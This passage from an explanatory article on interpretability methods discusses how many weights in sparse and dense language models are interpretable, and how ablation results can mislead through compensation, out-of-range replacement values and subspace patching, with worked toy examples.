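| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
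| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of a sample of non-zero weights in MLP layers. They exclude attention weights and zero weights, the latter making up 98 to 99% of the sparse models. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten new texts passes the threshold and is clearly above chance. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31%, which matches none of these columns for the sparse models.

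Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The sparse one had about six times as many interpretable weights. The absolute shares of interpretable weights are less certain, because changing the language model that wrote the rules moved them by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

A weight can fail the test without being part of any hidden reasoning, because the rules mostly concern one or two tokens and can't describe a weight that depends on the meaning of a sentence. One weight in the quote circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could look back up to eight tokens. In dense models, there is the added problem that most single weights have so little effect that there is hardly anything to explain. A passing score shows when a weight matters but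 not what it computes.

### When other parts compensate

Removing an important part may do little damage because the rest of the model compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in *The Hydra Effect*, which studied a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters as it recalled facts. When they removed an attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

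This model was trained without dropout, which had been an earlier explanation for self-repair. Normalisation is part of the cause. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation could make up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, though the amount varied a lot.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair involves no new activity. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Other parts opposed those neurons all the time, and the opposition faded when the neurons' signal did. Two invented cases show why a simple ablation can't tell this from a real backup:

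| Case | Intact score | Score without the main part | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup steps in | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 3 |
| An opposing part fades | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 |

Removing the main neurons can cause the same drop whether another part is a backup or an opposing part, but only a backup offers another route to the answer. To tell them apart, Ahmad and colleagues changed the main neurons' signal in steps and measured how other parts responded. For 68 of the 81 parts they could test, the response followed a straight line, and 52 of those were opposing parts. A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would have produced a bend. These results come mainly from one task, so they don't rule out real backups elsewhere.

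To detect compensation, researchers can measure a part's direct effect as well as its total effect. They measure the direct effect by removing the part while holding every other part at its original value, and the total effect by removing it and letting the others respond. In both invented cases, the direct effect is 10 and the total effect is 3, so the other parts compensate for 7. Researchers can then check what those parts did in the intact model, and remove them together with the main part.

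Compensation makes a necessary part look unimportant, so it can't easily explain the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw when they removed their circuits. Compensation is a bigger problem for tests that find little damage, including tests of single weights.

### Values that never occur in training

An ablation can also do damage because the replacement value is unlike anything the model has processed before. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Ahmad and colleagues measure such changes on a scale where the neuron's normal value is +1, the midpoint is 0 and the value for the opposite kind of statement is −1. Setting the neuron to zero for a true statement gives −5 on this scale. The model then receives a signal for "false" five times as strong as the normal one, so a large drop in accuracy would be weak evidence of how much the neuron usually contributes.

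Researchers can guard against this by using values from real inputs and staying within the range between matched examples, here from 4 to 6. If they replace several units, they should take all the values from the same input, because values that are normal individually may never occur together. Repeating the test with averages and resampled values shows whether the result depends on the method. Fixing the normalisation at its original scale, as Drori did, removes another source of distortion.

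### Waking a dormant route

Researchers often use subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component along one direction with its value from another input, instead of replacing whole units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that this method can create an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this interpretation.

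Two units are enough to show the problem. The first is −1 for male names and 1 for female names, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is always 0. A male name therefore gives (−1, 0) and a female name gives (1, 0). Now take the direction halfway between the two units,

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

and replace the male input's component along $v$ with the female one. The two components differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

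$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1)$$

The second unit is now 1, a value it doesn't take for either input, and the output changes. It looks as if the model reads gender from $v$, although it normally uses neither unit to do so.

The example also suggests a control, which is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers read. Here that part is the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so the patch has no effect. Copying both units at once gives (1, 0) and also has no effect.

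This problem is a bigger risk for the bridges than for the circuits in sparse models. Researchers usually change single nodes in the circuits, but a bridge turns a change to one sparse channel into a change along a direction that can mix many units of the dense model. The rise in single quotes would be stronger evidence if it remained under this control.
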